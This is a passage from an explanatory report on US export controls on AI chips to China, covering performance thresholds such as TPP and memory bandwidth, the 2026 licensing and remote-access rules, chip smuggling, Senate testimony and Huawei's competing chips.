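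The military argument for controlling these CPUs is indirect. CSET found that companies use them to run AI models, not to train them. Alibaba's cloud business, for example, advertised Intel CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models. Every model that runs on a CPU frees an AI chip for training. But Intel got 27 percent of its revenue from China in 2023, and Chinese customers who fear losing access to American CPUs may switch to domestic ones from Loongson, T-Head or HiSilicon before they have to. As Intel and AMD add matrix units under their new common standard, more ordinary server processors will fall under the controls unless BIS exempts them or raises the threshold.

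### What counts as a supercomputer

The 2022 rule also covers whole supercomputers. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), which is enough space for 400 racks of 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. An exporter may need a licence even for parts it could otherwise ship freely if it knows they will go into such a machine in China.

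This control fits weapons simulation much better than TPP does, because it measures performance on long numbers and adds it up across all the processors, including those in clusters. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit limit with their tensor cores. LineShine, China's fastest machine, reaches 22 times that limit. A rule about American parts did not stop its builders, because they used Chinese-designed CPUs.

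The definition covers AI clusters less reliably. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s have a combined peak of about 137 petaflops on their ordinary 32-bit units and very little FP64 capacity. By those figures, the cluster that trained one of China's leading models was not legally a supercomputer, though a cluster of 3,000 H800s would have been.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP covers FP64, but FP64 almost never determines an AI chip's score because the exporter uses the highest result among all formats. The H100's FP64 tensor cores would give it a TPP of 4,288, but its 16-bit performance raises the figure to 15,840. A manufacturer can therefore add or remove most of a chip's FP64 units without changing its TPP, which makes TPP a poor guide to the chip's usefulness for nuclear simulation.

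Memory bandwidth does not count either. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its bandwidth, and bandwidth matters more than TPP when a model generates text for a few users. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, but officials relented that summer.

A chip's TPP score also doesn't reflect how many chips the customer is buying. By TPP, 6.7 H20s equal one H200, and a buyer with enough money, electricity and network equipment can order as many as the manufacturer will sell. The military argument about general-purpose models concerns whole clusters, so a per-chip limit slows a large buyer only by forcing it to build a bigger, less efficient cluster.

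The buyer's identity matters at least as much as the hardware, and BIS covers it in separate rules. The 2022 controls covered exports to China and Macau. According to CSET, the 2023 rule added 43 more countries and, for the first time, made the location of a company's headquarters decisive. For example, CSET says officials would probably approve exports of H100s to Saudi Arabia for a subsidiary of a French cloud company but refuse them for a subsidiary of Alibaba.

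### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 BIS eased its rules on selling data-centre chips to China and used memory bandwidth as a formal limit. Officials now review export applications case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security names two chips that qualify, both close to the limits. The H200 has a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,900, based on about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 and B300 exceed both limits.

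Several conditions deal with matters that TPP misses:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm its performance.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
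- The application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The cap rises with American demand. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, enough for 244 clusters the size of DeepSeek's. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to customers in China and Macau. Officials still presume they will refuse a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's data centre in another country. The US government takes a 25 percent fee on the sales, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

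Those researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how much the H200 decision narrowed the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best one Nvidia could export. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, so its TPP is 56,000. That is 23.6 times the H20's TPP of 2,368 and 3.54 times the H200's. In TPP per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

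Part of both gaps comes from FP4. For a developer who trains in longer numbers, the better comparison is at 16 bits, where the B300 is about 15 times as fast as the H20 and 2.3 times as fast as the H200. The estimate also ignores memory bandwidth. The B300 has only twice the bandwidth of the H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200, so for generating text in small batches, the decision changed much less than you would expect from the estimate. Nvidia's newer Rubin, with more than four times the H200's bandwidth, has since widened the gap again.

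### Few licensed chips reached China

Even with an export licence, a sale goes ahead only if the buyer and the buyer's government want it. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China from December 2025 to May 2026, according to House of Representatives records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries read "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July.

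Part of the reason was that China required its own import licences and only began approving H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licences but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is at most 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. The company then stopped shipments, and Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

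### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in Malaysia, sending its data there over the internet and downloading the finished model. CSET pointed out in 2023 that the rules allowed this as long as the data centre's owner was not based in an embargoed country.

BIS restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million.

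The threshold of 12 million applies the score to a whole installation. It equals about 758 H200s or 214 B300s (just under three racks of 72). DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to about 32 million, so a Chinese company could not rent a cluster of that size abroad without a licence. With 757 H200s running as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips did, it could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about 147 days instead of 54. The threshold is therefore better at blocking large training runs than at stopping a developer who is willing to take longer to train a model of 2024 size.

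Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot nominally divide a training cluster into several. Unconnected centres are apparently counted separately. This is little help to a company training a model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but many copies of a finished model can easily run at unconnected sites. A company that wants thousands of software agents could therefore rent some computing power from each of several providers.

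The rule also requires a licence if a data centre buys chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese customers. Centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that someone will divert them to China. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule that introduced this requirement also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced.

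The rule quickly affected business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud contracts that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm also expects Chinese developers to do more of their training in China and run the finished models in foreign data centres.

### Smuggling

SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. At the 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts per chip of an NVL72 rack, that would be roughly 800,000 to 900,000 chips, and more if they are older models that use less power. Even if the true number is half that, far more restricted chips entered China illegally than Nvidia sold there under licence that autumn. The estimate comes from a single firm, however, and smuggling is hard to measure. The PLA purchase records and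 the 56 chips that C4ADS traced confirm that the trade exists, but not how large it is.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that the company's chips are being smuggled. He testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, and *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them.

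Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Huang said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to look in some of the boxes, but he told the committee he had not believed it was diverting chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having lied earlier when he said Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. A Republican senator is also demanding the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Until those letters are public, it is hard to judge how much Nvidia knew.

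Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, describes Fleet Intelligence, a system Nvidia developed to detect smuggling. According to Mollman, it helps identify where chips are. Huang added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government must work together. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

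The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named remote access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as a second way around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule singles out these three countries and two others.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese alternatives?

Opponents of the controls argue that they give Chinese companies both a reason to develop their own chips and a market without American competitors. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the controls to Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop the United States and continental Europe from building rival industries.

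Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, gives this argument some support. Its training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than previously planned, and a version for processing prompts should follow in the third quarter. Huawei says each is about twice as powerful as its predecessor, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is also looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, although its chips still trail Nvidia's best. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, a claim that ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) repeats from The Register, but Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is hard to establish.

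Outselling Nvidia in China has become easier, though, since Nvidia sells so little there. Supporters of the controls look instead at total output, where Huawei is far behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period if Nvidia's grew faster. The estimate predates Huawei's faster schedule for new designs, but releasing designs sooner does not add factory capacity. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September conference that it could not meet demand.

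Part of the shortage comes from other American rules, which restrict the equipment that factories need to make advanced chips and, since 2024, high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies make an older generation of that memory, HBM2, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. Their progress probably matters more for Huawei's output than whether Nvidia is allowed to sell the H200.

The evidence for a shortage is therefore stronger than the evidence that Chinese chips have made up for the shortage. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so China can design a comparable chip, but it cannot yet make nearly as many. The main argument against selling China hundreds of thousands of H200s is that they would add capacity Huawei could not supply.

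The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that American sales would slow Chinese development. Washington approved more than 879,000 chips, but Beijing limited how many its companies could import. Beijing has evidently decided to support its own industry even when American chips are available. Looser rules in 2022 might have delayed that decision, but loosening them now would probably do little to reverse it.
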